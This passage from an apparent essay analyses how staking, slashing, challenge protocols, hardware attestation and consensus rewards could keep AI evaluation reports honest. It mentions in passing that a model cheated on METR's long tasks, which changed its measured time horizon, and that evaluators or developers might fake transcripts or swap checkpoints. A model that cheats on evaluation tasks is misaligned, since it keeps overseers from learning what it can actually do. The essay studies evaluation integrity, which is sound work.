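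Mamageishvili and Felten also pay checkers who respond correctly. Every checker then checks every time, so a false claim is certain to be found. But checkers will take part willingly only if the system pays each of them, on average, at least the full cost of a check. In the example, that is $90,000 per checker for every report, which removes the main saving of optimistic acceptance. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) has a similar cost because it assigns the same task to several operators, who must each submit an answer.

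Attention challenges also require everyone to get exactly the same result. Conway and colleagues achieve this with special arithmetic that gives identical outputs on every machine. But two honest runs of an AI evaluation through an API will rarely produce identical transcripts. Checkers could instead run a fixed scoring program on the evaluator's transcripts, but that would only prove that they had processed the files, not that they had noticed the model cheating.

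### Is honesty "strictly dominant"?

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator: A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty*, propose a challenge system for arbitrary tasks, including AI evaluation. A developer would publish a task made up of several benchmarks. Teams would post bonds, run every step and publish fingerprinted records, which challengers could attack for profit. Shi and Joo claim that truth-telling is "strictly dominant", which means that it is the best choice whatever anyone else does. Their condition is

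bond > cost of a challenge / probability that the result contains an error

This condition gets harder to meet as people become more honest. If a challenge costs $90,000, the bond must exceed $9 million when 1% of results are wrong and $90 million when 0.1% are. If everyone is honest, no bond is large enough, which is the verifier's dilemma again.

The condition also leaves out what the evaluator gains by lying. Suppose 10% of results are wrong and each wrong result has a 10% chance of being challenged. (Shi and Joo use one symbol for these two probabilities, though they are different.) A $1 million bond satisfies the condition, since $90,000/0.1 is $900,000. But an evaluator who could gain $2 million by lying would accept a 10% chance of losing $1 million.

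If nobody challenges, lying is profitable, so honesty can't be a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever others do. Shi and Joo also make the weaker claim that correctness is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone. That claim also fails where the three assumptions of *It Takes Two* hold.

Shi and Joo partly concede this. They say deterrence requires economically motivated challengers, and suggest funding some to investigate regardless of expected profit. That might well work, but it is a form of paid checking and would cost the same. They also expect better AI to reduce the cost of finding errors towards zero, which would help a great deal. In the *opML* equilibrium, the rate of cheating is proportional to the cost of a check, so if a check cost $900 instead of $90,000, evaluators would falsify one report in 10,000.

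### Cheats who challenge themselves

A cheat who expects to be challenged can file the challenge first under a second identity. If the winning challenger receives the entire stake, the cheat recovers all of it. If the challenger gets half and the system burns the rest, the cheat loses half. An $18 million stake then deters no better than a $9 million stake lost in full, and the system would need a $36 million stake to restore the original deterrent.

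The cheat doesn't have to decide this in advance. It can stay silent until an honest challenger appears, then rush to file its own challenge. *Hollow Victory* (2025) shows that, in rollup disputes, higher rewards or more challengers can increase the share of the stake that a cheat recovers. It proposes holding the reward in escrow, or using commit-reveal so that the cheat can't see a challenge coming. Both have drawbacks, such as extra transactions.

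*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) studies whether a system can meet two goals when some challengers are the cheater's accomplices: honest challengers of a false result should not lose money on average, and the cheater and its accomplices together should lose at least a set share of the stake.

If only the first valid challenger gets a reward, a cheat who controls the order of challenges can always put an accomplice first, so honest challengers lose what they spent on finding the error. If an outside party auctions the first place, competing bids use up the reward and honest challengers still lose. A fair random draw can work, but the reward must then cover the initial costs of everyone who tried.

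Giving every valid challenger an equal share of the reward stops the cheat from shutting others out, because being first no longer matters. But the pool must then cover the full costs of every challenger. Suppose that 20 people each spend $90,000 on finding an error and $10,000 on pursuing the dispute. An equal split requires a reward of $2 million, compared with $1.81 million for a fair draw with a single winner, where only the winner pays for the dispute.

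Lee and colleagues nevertheless call the shared design "scale-free", meaning that the stake needn't grow with the number of challengers. Let N be the number of challengers, A the number of accomplices among them, c the full cost per challenger, α the share of the stake paid out in rewards, and η the share that the cheating side must lose. Honest challengers break even if αS ≥ Nc. The accomplices recover A/N of the rewards, so the cheating side loses enough if α ≤ (1 − η)N/A. Putting the two together, N cancels out:

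S ≥ cA/(1 − η)

With five accomplices, a cost of $100,000 each and a required loss of 80%, the stake comes to $2.5 million. This is enough to pay 20 challengers a total of $2 million, with the remaining $500,000 burned. Forty challengers would need $4 million, which is more than the whole stake.

The cancellation doesn't account for α being at most 1. The stake must therefore always be at least Nc, so it grows with the number of challengers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only while accomplices make up more than 1 − η of the challengers. But in that range cA/(1 − η) is already larger than Nc, so the stake still depends on N.

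This is unlikely to matter much for AI evaluation, which would have few challengers. A bigger problem is that the first goal covers only cases where the result is false. If just 1% of reports are false, each of the 20 challengers must earn enough from every successful challenge to cover the cost of about 100 checks, and the pool rises from $2 million to about $180 million.

Burning part of the stake guarantees that a cheat loses something, however many identities it has. Mamageishvili and Felten say that rollups do this in practice, while Lee and colleagues say that challenge protocols generally don't. Burning also shrinks the reward for checking. In the *opML* equilibrium, paying the challenger the full $18 million gives a cheating rate of 0.5%, and burning half of it raises the rate to 1%. Still, some unrecoverable loss seems necessary, because a cheat who can get everything back has little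 to fear from being caught.

Money taken from a cheat could pay for later checks, as in Truebit. This hurts the cheat as much as destroying the money would, provided that the cheat can't get it back. Teutsch and Reitwießner give an example of how a cheat could otherwise profit. If the deposit is 10 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and the expected jackpot is 1,000 ETH, a cheat could post a false answer, challenge it and come out 990 ETH ahead. For AI evaluators, the money could reward people who find honest mistakes.

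### Deposits against frivolous challenges

Landis also considers people who challenge without checking anything. If the adjudicator does the investigating, a blind challenger wins R when the report is false and loses her deposit otherwise. Blind challenges are unprofitable only if the deposit exceeds qR/(1 − q), where q is again the rate of cheating. With a $9 million reward and 1% of reports false, that threshold is about $91,000, slightly more than the cost of a real check. If the adjudicator also wrongly condemns 1% of honest reports, blind challenges succeed almost twice as often and the threshold rises to about $183,000.

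Few independent researchers could afford a large deposit. Shi and Joo suggest tying the challenger's deposit to the size of the original bond, which would exclude the most people where the stakes are highest. It would be better to dismiss any challenge that doesn't identify a specific transcript, calculation or missing record. Challenges filed without checking the evaluation would then nearly always fail, and a small deposit would be enough to discourage them.

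Deposits work less well against people who profit from delay. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe someone who stands to lose 1,000 ETH from a result and gives up a 10 ETH deposit to delay it. A rival AI company might forfeit $100,000 to postpone a competitor's launch. Conway and colleagues calculate that in the worst case each dishonest challenger adds the length of a full dispute to the wait. Five two-week challenges would delay a result by ten weeks, unless the adjudicator heard them together.

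### What a challenger of an AI evaluation would need

Conway and colleagues rely on a single honest checker being enough to expose a false result. If each checker has a 50% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is 99.9% with ten checkers but only 75% with two. An AI evaluation may well have closer to two checkers, because most people can't get what a challenger needs.

Challengers first need access to the model that the evaluator tested. Even after release, outsiders can test only the public version, while the evaluator may have used an earlier checkpoint or a variant without refusals. A developer could agree to keep the tested version available until the challenge window closes, but it would still decide who could use it.

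The test questions may also be secret, since a published test can end up in a model's training data. Challengers could use the registered fingerprints that Wohnig and colleagues propose to check that nobody had changed the questions, but not to judge whether the questions were good. A system could let a few vetted challengers see the questions under a confidentiality agreement, but it would then depend on those people and on whoever chose them.

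Re-scoring existing transcripts takes much less computing than rerunning a long evaluation, so challengers with access to the transcripts will mostly look for errors visible in them. They are much more likely to catch a miscounted score than a swapped model. A stake based on the average chance of exposure would be larger than necessary for miscounted scores and far too small for swapped models.

Some errors surface only months later, for instance when users discover an ability that the evaluation missed. At the capital costs that Shang and colleagues use, locking up $18 million for a week costs roughly $16,000 to $26,000, while locking it up for a year costs $850,000 to $1.3 million. A $200,000 evaluation fee would not cover the cost for a year.

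A compromise would be to use two windows. Readers would wait a week or two before relying on the result, while challengers looked for errors in the transcripts. Most of the stake would then return to the evaluator, and a smaller part would stay locked for a year, but readers wouldn't have to wait for that second window to end. Keeping $2 million locked for that year would cost about $94,000 to $148,000, which is still at least 47% of the fee. For a lie that survived the first window, the locked $2 million would deter a gain of $2 million only if the chance of exposure during the rest of the year were above 50%.

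## How a disputed evaluation result is settled

Once someone has challenged an attestation, the adjudicator can make very few mistakes. In the example of a $200,000 fee and a $2 million temptation, staking works only if the adjudicator wrongly condemns fewer than one in a thousand of the honest reports it examines. Whether anyone can be that accurate depends on what the two sides dispute. If they dispute what a computer produced, the adjudicator can repeat the computation. If they dispute whether a score is too high, it can order more runs and compare the averages. If they accept every transcript but disagree about how to count it, a person has to decide.

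### Provable faults and agreed faults

In the white paper for its EIGEN token, Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenAI, classifies faults by who can recognise them. Anyone can prove some faults mathematically, such as a validator signing two conflicting blocks of transactions, by comparing the signatures. Eigen Labs calls other faults "intersubjective", meaning that any two reasonable people who were paying attention would agree about them, even though a blockchain can't check them. If a validator reports that one bitcoin is worth one dollar, people can see the error, but the blockchain can't look up the price. A third kind of fault is apparent only to the victim. If the people entrusted with pieces of a secret put them together and read it, the owner may find out but can't prove it to anyone else.

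An AI evaluator who signs two different scores for the same run commits a provable fault. If an evaluator reports 90% and everyone who repeats the test gets about 50%, observers will agree that something went wrong. But an evaluator who suspects that a developer trained a model on secret test questions may be right but fail to convince anyone.

Eigen Labs says that faults in running AI code are objective in principle but hard to write slashing rules for. It also notes that some faults can be established only by people who were watching when they happened. A swapped checkpoint may be one of these, because nobody can retest it after the developer withdraws it.

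For faults that no program can prove, designers have proposed either slashing whoever disagrees with the majority or letting a committee decide. Eigen Labs warns that both methods can punish honest people. It also observes that agreeing on clear rules beforehand leaves less to argue about. For an evaluator, that would mean specifying the harness, the number of runs and how cheating is treated before the test starts.

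### Repeating the computation exactly

Repeating a computation may not settle a dispute, because two runs of the same model often differ even when both were done honestly. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics cards don't all add in the same order. A tiny difference can change one word of the output, and every later word then depends on the changed one.

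EigenAI avoids this by fixing everything that could affect the result. The customer signs a request that names the model, the software versions, the type of graphics card and the starting number for the random number generator. The operator runs the model, signs a receipt with fingerprints of the request and the output, and publishes an encrypted copy of both. If somebody challenges the output, the protocol draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by stake. Each verifier repeats the request inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Several parties hold shares of the decryption key and release them only to enclaves running the approved program. The verifier then compares its output with the operator's byte by byte.

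With this arrangement, a committee can check a confidential transcript without reading it. That would remove one obstacle to challenging evaluations of unreleased models.

In the company's own tests, two machines with Nvidia H100 graphics cards ran 1,000 summarising, reasoning and coding prompts, and every fingerprint matched over 10,000 runs. No fingerprints matched between an H100 and an older A100. The fingerprints covered both the text and the model's internal scores for each candidate word, and these scores differed by only about 0.0000001. The text may often have been the same, but an adjudicator comparing fingerprints would still have found a mismatch. Making the outputs repeatable slowed the model by about 1.8%.

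In tests by Alves and colleagues, faulty memory made some outputs differ until the team switched on error correction. Without it, an honest operator with a bad memory chip would have looked like a cheat, which casts doubt on their claim that honest operators are never penalised.

The voting rule creates another risk. The operator keeps its stake only if at least two-thirds of the committee reports a match, so slightly more than a third can slash an honest operator. Alves and colleagues assume that at least two-thirds of the stake is honest. Suppose the protocol draws 20 verifiers at random from a pool that is exactly two-thirds honest, and the dishonest ones always vote against the operator. They would get the seven votes they need about 52% of the time. If 90% of the pool were honest, the risk would fall to about 0.24%, which is still above the limit of one in a thousand, though a larger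 committee would reduce it.

### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used by Gensyn, a company that builds tools for checking AI computations. Two computing providers run the same task. If their answers differ, a referee looks for the first point at which their computations diverged, which saves the referee from repeating the whole job.

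Suppose two providers each train a model for 8,000 steps and record a fingerprint of it every 400 steps. The referee compares the two lists of fingerprints and finds the first interval where they differ. The providers repeat those 400 steps, this time recording a fingerprint every 20 steps, and the referee again finds the first interval where they differ. They then repeat those 20 steps and record every one, which shows the referee the exact step where the results diverged. The referee uses a similar comparison within that step to find the first mathematical operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, where the same inputs gave different outputs. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

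Evaluators mostly run models instead of training them, and the method also works for running them. Gensyn points out in *Verde Verification System In Production* that a verifier who has the finished text can check all of it in one pass through the model, without generating it again word by word.

Verde also works across different types of graphics card, because its software makes them all add numbers in the same order. But this about doubles the time needed to run an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The software also works on only one card at a time and at a higher numerical precision than developers commonly use, so it isn't ready for the largest models.

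The method needs at least one honest provider. If both providers lie and give different answers, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong answer. If they give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle. Arun and colleagues leave provider payment to future work.

Gensyn uses Verde in Judge, an AI system that grades answers. Judge's first job was to settle bets that AI models placed on reasoning problems, according to Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*. Gensyn cautions that Verde shows the declared model produced the output, but the output may still be wrong. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe a related tool that issues receipts for more than 40 open-source models, and they warn that "a receipt is not a lie detector". If an AI grader decided that a model had cheated, a challenger could use a receipt to confirm that the grader gave that verdict, but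 not that the verdict was right.

Evaluations of the most advanced models mostly can't be re-executed exactly. Only the developer has the model, so an evaluator who uses an API can't issue a receipt for a computation on the developer's machines. METR's tasks also let the model use tools, and EigenAI does not yet record what outside tools return.

### Secure hardware as a witness

Secure hardware can prevent some disputes by recording evidence during the original run. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for evaluators and developers who don't trust each other. The evaluator loads its encrypted questions and scoring code into an enclave, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test, then the hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes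 into a public log. Users can later get proof that the model answering them is the one the evaluator tested.

A hardware signature would have helped SecureBio, which had to take OpenAI's word for which checkpoint it was testing. The signature would also expose most fabricated runs, because an evaluator can't forge it.

The prototype is slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens in the enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics card. Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a graphics card and leaves out the cost of the enclave. They expect newer graphics cards with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

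Compressing the model also affects its score. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4%, while the uncompressed model on a graphics card scored 58.9%. If a developer releases the uncompressed version, a certificate for the compressed one covers a somewhat different system.

Everyone must also trust the company that makes the hardware, which in the prototype is Amazon. Running the test on several manufacturers' hardware would let readers choose which signature to believe, but a single compromised enclave could then leak the model or the questions. An enclave will also certify a result even if the task itself is broken.

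### When two honest runs give different scores

If an evaluation can't be re-executed exactly, a challenger can only run the test again and compare scores. The adjudicator must then decide how large a difference is suspicious.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfiCoEvalChain*, measured how much honest scores vary. They ran several models ten times each on one machine, with minor changes to the settings that control how a model chooses its words. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard deviation of a model's scores averaged 1.67 percentage points across the models, nearly twice the standard deviation of 0.91 among the top ten models on the leaderboard. On LiveCodeBench, another coding test, a model's scores varied less between runs (1.68) than the top models' scores differed from each other (3.08).

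Suppose two honest evaluators each run the same model n times and report their averages. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run, then 95% of the time the averages will differ by less than

1.96 × σ × √(2/n)

With σ at 1.67, this comes to about 4.6 points for single runs and 1.5 points for ten-run averages. But a 95% threshold would wrongly flag one honest pair in 20, and the staking example allows only about one in a thousand. The stricter threshold makes cheating harder to catch. The last column below shows how often it would catch an evaluator who took an honest average and added five points:

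| Runs by each side | Threshold at 95% | Threshold at 99.9% | Five-point lies caught at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 7.8 points | 12% |
| 3 | 2.7 points | 4.5 points | 65% |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 3.5 points | 93% |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | over 99% |

Ten runs each would therefore be enough to catch a five-point lie, but they can be expensive. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning effort. Ten runs would cost about $260,000, more than the fee in the example.

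The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that scores follow a bell curve, that both evaluators would get the same average over many runs, and that the adjudicator knows σ. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of σ, which also varies between models. For Llama-3-8B it was 2.63, which raises the 95% threshold for single runs to 7.3 points. That model's ten scores ranged from 54.9% to 63.4%, so a challenger who could choose which run to submit might appear to refute an honest result by 8.5 points. Both sides need to fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

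The weakest assumption is that honest evaluators share the same average score. Yang and colleagues also ran their tests across different graphics cards, settings and subsets of questions. Phi-4-Mini then averaged 68.9% on HumanEval, compared with 64.8% on the single machine, and Qwen-3-14B's average on LiveCodeBench fell from 54.7% to 43.5%. Extra runs can't fix this because they shrink the threshold but not the gap between averages, so two honest evaluators with different settings would look more suspicious the more runs they did.

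Yang and colleagues propose paying evaluators according to how close their results are to the group's median. They report that decentralised testing cut the standard deviation to 0.28, but each of their decentralised scores is an average of ten results. For the five smaller models on HumanEval, the standard deviation fell from 1.92 to 0.51, and averaging ten independent runs would alone have reduced it to 0.61. A single evaluator could therefore get most of that improvement by repeating the test and averaging the results.

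Claims about rankings are even harder to check. The formula in *InfiCoEvalChain* gives 26 runs of each model as the number needed to tell apart two models that differ by 0.91 points, but a test with that many runs would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 53 runs of each.

### Disputes that more runs cannot settle

ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In July 2026, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

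Five weeks later, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of results for a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves reasoning and condenses long conversations. The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but at maximum effort the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness alone made a difference of nearly 36 points.

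Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare all models under the same minimal conditions, which it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to handle. The adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. After OpenAI made its case in a blog post, ARC Prize itself decided to report both scores and label them. Its announcement mentions no appeal procedure.

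ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses, but people sometimes quote the scores without the harness labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW itself had made the same comparison. Slashing ARC Prize would have made no sense, since the mistake came from people who quoted its scores without the labels.

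METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol pose a similar problem. An exact replay would produce the same transcripts, and the time horizon would still be 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating is scored. New runs might not settle the dispute either. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a second evaluator with different prompts could get a different result. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

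METR itself decided how to treat the cheating. It already had a usual rule, so an adjudicator could at least check whether METR had followed it. OpenAI, the developer, had the right to block some conclusions, but this gave neither side a way to appeal to a neutral party. METR's post describes no procedure for a reader who thinks 71 hours is the better estimate to challenge the result.

### What an appeal could fix

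Formal appeals are rare in these designs. The nearest equivalent is in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), where a client pays one party to train a model and an auditor to check the work. If the auditor reports a fault, the client can reject the model or take legal action against the trainer. The client can also dispute the auditor's finding if it thinks the evidence is wrong or if another auditor disagrees.

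An appeal could make slashing much safer. Suppose a panel catches 90% of the false reports it examines but wrongly condemns 2% of the honest ones, which is about 20 times the rate the staking example can tolerate. If a second panel of the same quality hears every appeal, and its mistakes are independent of the first panel's, only 0.04% of honest evaluators lose twice. The two panels would still catch 81% of false reports. The scheme works, provided the evaluator keeps its stake until the appeal is over.

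The panels' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because both would read the same transcripts. If half of the first panel's wrongful verdicts came from evidence that would mislead anyone, at least 1% of honest evaluators would still lose their stakes, and the scheme would fail again. Appeals are good at correcting carelessness, bias or a badly chosen panel, but they can't clarify an ambiguous rule.

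### When to slash and when to correct

The safest grounds for slashing are faults that an adjudicator can establish without interpreting anything:

| Dispute | What can settle it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator signed contradictory records of one run | A comparison of the signatures | Slashing |
| An exact rerun gives a different output | More reruns on other machines | Slashing if the evaluator can't explain the mismatch |
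| The transcripts don't add up to the published score | The agreed scoring program | Correction |
| New runs give a much lower or higher score | Repeated runs with the same settings | A second evaluation |
| The parties prefer different harnesses or scoring rules | Judgement | Both results, clearly labelled |
| The parties disagree about what a result means for safety | Judgement | A published dissent |

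The chance to explain a mismatch matters in cases like EigenAI's faulty memory. An evaluator could repeat the run on another machine and, if the new output matched the challenger's, withdraw the first output and pay for the check. Repeated errors explained as accidents would be a reason to investigate if they always favoured the developer.

A reasonable rule for enforcing corrections would let an evaluator correct a proven scoring error within, say, two weeks without penalty, and slash part of its stake if it refused. The adjudicator wouldn't have to guess whether the original error was deliberate, and evaluators such as SecureBio could keep publishing errata without fear of losing money.

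These rules would miss an evaluator who invents transcripts and signs consistent records of them. If the developer's server log contradicts the transcripts, one of the two is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If the developer signed a receipt for every response as it left the server, with the model's fingerprint attached, the evaluator couldn't invent responses and the developer couldn't later deny sending them. A developer who secretly swapped checkpoints would have to sign a false receipt, so the developer would need to post a stake too.

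## Judging evaluators by their agreement with one another

Rerunning a computation can expose a wrong output, but many judgements in AI evaluation have no known right answer, such as how good a test question is, whether a chatbot's reply deserves four points out of five, or how capable a new model is. Several designs therefore collect answers from a group of evaluators and treat the typical answer as correct. They pay the evaluators who come close to it, and some also take money from those who don't, which is called consensus slashing.

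Consensus avoids some of the difficulties described so far because it needs no challenger or adjudicator, and several people check every result. But this is expensive when a single evaluation costs $90,000, since five would cost $450,000. The bigger problem is that evaluators can agree on a wrong result.

### Three ways to reward agreement

*PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network where people with spare graphics cards run language models for customers. Validators must stake tokens, and each round a randomly chosen committee of them scores the quality of the answers. A program on the blockchain finds the median score, and any validator whose score differs from it by more than a set threshold loses a fixed share of its stake. The program runs on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have no market value, so these penalties haven't cost anyone real money.

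Liu and colleagues argue that honest validators will keep the median close to the truth as long as fewer than a third of validators are malicious. They concede that this limit may not hold in practice. Their payment rule also gives honest and dishonest validators alike a reason to mark answers down. If α is the agreed quality score, from 0 to 1, and β is the validators' guaranteed share of the payment, then validators receive

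β + (1 − α)(1 − β)

With β at 30%, as in the tests, validators get 30% of the money for an answer scored as perfect and 65% for one scored at 0.5, so they earn more by giving lower scores. Slashing can't correct this, because if all the validators mark answers down, the median falls too.

Yang and colleagues reward closeness instead of setting a cut-off. Evaluators stake tokens to take part and then use commit-reveal, so that nobody sees another evaluator's score before committing to their own. Each evaluator's score s gets a weight based on its distance from the median M:

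w = exp(−(s − M)²/(2σ²))

Here σ is between 1 and 1.5 times the median distance of the scores from M. The evaluators share a fixed pool of 100 tokens in proportion to their weights. In a simulation of these payments, most evaluators earned between 7.5 and 14 tokens, and about 3% earned almost nothing. Yang and colleagues describe no dishonest evaluators in the experiment, so the mechanism probably withheld pay from honest ones. They nevertheless take the result as a sign that the mechanism finds and penalises outliers.

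Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose panels of auditors who check an AI system's reasoning step by step. An auditor who disagrees with the panel's verdict risks a penalty, and the risk depends on the auditor's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1:

chance of slashing = p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r)

In the worked example, this chance ranges from 35% for an auditor with a perfect reputation to 50% for one with none. An auditor earns 6 tokens for agreeing and loses 8 when slashed. After each vote, the auditor's reputation moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the auditor agreed with the verdict and towards 0 otherwise.

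Huang and colleagues calculate that an honest human auditor who errs 30% of the time would still earn at least 3 tokens per vote on average. This calculation assumes that the verdict is always right, but their other assumptions suggest that it often won't be. A reasoning step passes only if auditors holding two-thirds of the stake approve it, which means four votes out of five when stakes are equal. If 10% of auditors always vote wrongly and the rest are honest but err 30% of the time, a sound step gets those four votes only about 39% of the time.

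Under those conditions, an auditor who approves a sound step agrees with the verdict 53% of the time, while one who rejects it agrees 84% of the time. On a flawed step, an auditor who votes to reject agrees with the verdict 98% of the time. An auditor on such a panel therefore profits most by rejecting every step without reading it.

### The evaluator who found more

Suppose five evaluators measure what percentage of a set of dangerous hacking tasks a model can complete. Four use a standard harness and report 20, 21, 22 and 21. The fifth spends an extra month improving the model's tools and prompts, and reports 45. The table shows what happens under the payment rule in *InfiCoEvalChain*, with σ equal to the median distance, and under PolyLink's rule with a threshold of five points.

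| Reported score | Distance from the median | Share of 100 tokens | Slashed under PolyLink's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 18.9 | No |
| 21 | 0 | 31.1 | No |
| 22 | 1 | 18.9 | No |
| 21 | 0 | 31.1 | No |
| 45 | 24 | 0 | Yes |

If the score of 45 is genuine, the only evaluator who found out what the model can do gets nothing under one rule and loses part of its stake under the other. This is realistic, since OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. The median is popular because it limits how far a single liar can move the result, but it also limits the influence of an evaluator who alone is right.

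The table also shows how sensitive the payments are to noise. The evaluators who reported 20 and 22 earned about 40% less than the two who reported 21, though a one-point difference is well within the normal variation between honest runs. If a third evaluator had reported 21, the median distance would have been zero, and the formula would have divided by it.

Next time, the fifth evaluator will know that it can save a month's work and collect its share by using the standard harness. If all evaluators reason the same way, their reports will converge on whatever the easiest common method finds. Underestimating a dangerous capability is the worst way to err, and a low score only shows that the evaluators failed to get the model to do something, even if the model can do it.

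Disagreement is still a good reason to look more closely. A success is much easier to verify than a failure. If the fifth evaluator hands over transcripts in which the model completes 45% of the tasks without cheating, an adjudicator can check them one by one. If the transcripts hold up, 45% should become the published result, and the other four should correct their reports without losing money. If they don't, the adjudicator has much better evidence against the fifth evaluator than its distance from the median.

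### PeerBench

PeerBench, the community platform that Wohnig and colleagues propose, uses consensus mainly to judge the tests. Contributors write private tests, reviewers rate them, and model creators register their models to be tested. A central server assigns the work and publishes leaderboards. Each test goes through five steps:

1. A contributor submits a test and a program that scores the answers. The server records a fingerprint of both.
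2. The server puts the test to every registered model. The contributor stores the answers and calculates the scores.
3. The server assigns the test to randomly chosen reviewers and requires at least three valid reviews. Reviewers see small random portions of the test, rerun the scoring, and rate the test's quality as −1, 0, 1 or 2.
4. The server averages the ratings, giving more weight to reviewers with better reputations, and uses the result to decide how much the test counts.
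5. When the server retires the test, it publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews, so that anyone can compare them with the fingerprint.

If q is the average rating and ρ is the contributor's reputation, the test's weight in each model's score is

max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)}

A contributor's reputation grows with the total of their tests' ratings and with bonuses for proof of expertise. If a contributor has 200 reputation points, a test of theirs that reviewers rated 0 still gets a weight of 0.6. A test rated 1 from a contributor with no reputation gets 0.7, which is only slightly more. Prolific contributors could therefore influence the leaderboard with poor tests.

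A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the final consensus. Correlation has an advantage over distance from the median because it doesn't penalize consistent strictness. A reviewer who always rates tests one point lower than everybody else still has a perfect correlation.

But the consensus includes the reviewer's own rating. With three equally weighted reviewers whose ratings are unrelated, each reviewer's correlation with the average would be 1/√3, or about 0.58, so someone who rated tests at random could appear fairly reliable. Comparing each reviewer only with the others would solve this. Reviewers can also see one another's ratings of the same test, and PeerBench's fingerprints cover the tests but not the reviews, so the last to review can copy earlier ratings without reading anything.

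Wohnig and colleagues describe staking as part of an "ideal workflow", but their description of the prototype's setup also includes collateral, so it is unclear how much of the slashing exists. In the ideal workflow, the platform would slash participants for malicious tests or "systematic deviation from consensus" and give the money to honest contributors. They specify no amounts and report no case of slashing.

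The two grounds for slashing deserve different treatment. Anyone can prove that a contributor's published test doesn't match the fingerprint, or that the scoring program gives a different result from the one reported. Systematic deviation from other reviewers proves only that a reviewer has unusual opinions. A specialist who recognises that popular biology questions are trivial would deviate in this way, even though PeerBench needs such a reviewer most.

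### Copying and shared mistakes

Commit-reveal prevents evaluators from copying one another during a round, but they can still copy a number that everyone already knows. Yang and colleagues rely on a focal point, the answer that people who can't communicate expect each other to choose, and hope that it will be the truth. But if the developer has already announced a score of 21, evaluators can converge on that number just as easily, and reporting it takes no work.

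Their payment rule would even pay someone who copies the announced score more than an honest evaluator. An honest evaluator's score varies from run to run, so it usually differs from the median. If there are many honest evaluators, their scores follow a bell curve, and the announced score equals their average, the copier earns 41% more than an honest evaluator when σ is 1.5 times the median distance, and 79% more when σ equals it. The copier also saves the cost of the evaluation.

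Evaluators who do all the work may still make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested a large language model as a judge on 50 genuine answers and 50 false ones. It flagged 49 of the false answers as false, but also six of the genuine ones. If every other validator used this judge and got the same verdicts, they would agree on all six errors, and the system would slash a validator who used a better judge.

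The experiments in *InfiCoEvalChain* show that results can agree closely with one another and still be questionable. Qwen-3-14B averaged about 11 points lower on coding problems under varied settings than on a single machine, yet the averages from each round under varied settings had a standard deviation of only 0.48 points. An evaluator who reported the single-machine score to that group would have looked like a fraud, although that score may be closer to what the model can do with good settings.

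Huang and colleagues acknowledge that auditors' errors may be correlated and suggest using auditors built on different families of models. This would make shared mistakes less likely, but it would also produce more honest disagreement, which their system penalizes. A designer who wants independent opinions has to let auditors disagree honestly without being penalized.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

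Economists have developed a subtler approach called peer prediction, which pays people for reports that help predict what others will report, without requiring the reports to match. The difference matters most when someone has evidence for an unpopular answer.

Suppose evaluators find a certain model dangerous only 10% of the time. One evaluator finds signs of danger, and thinks there is now a 40% chance that a second evaluator will also report danger. If the system pays for matching answers, she should say "safe", because the second evaluator probably will. Under peer prediction, her score is

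log(probability of the second report, given hers) − log(probability of the second report beforehand)

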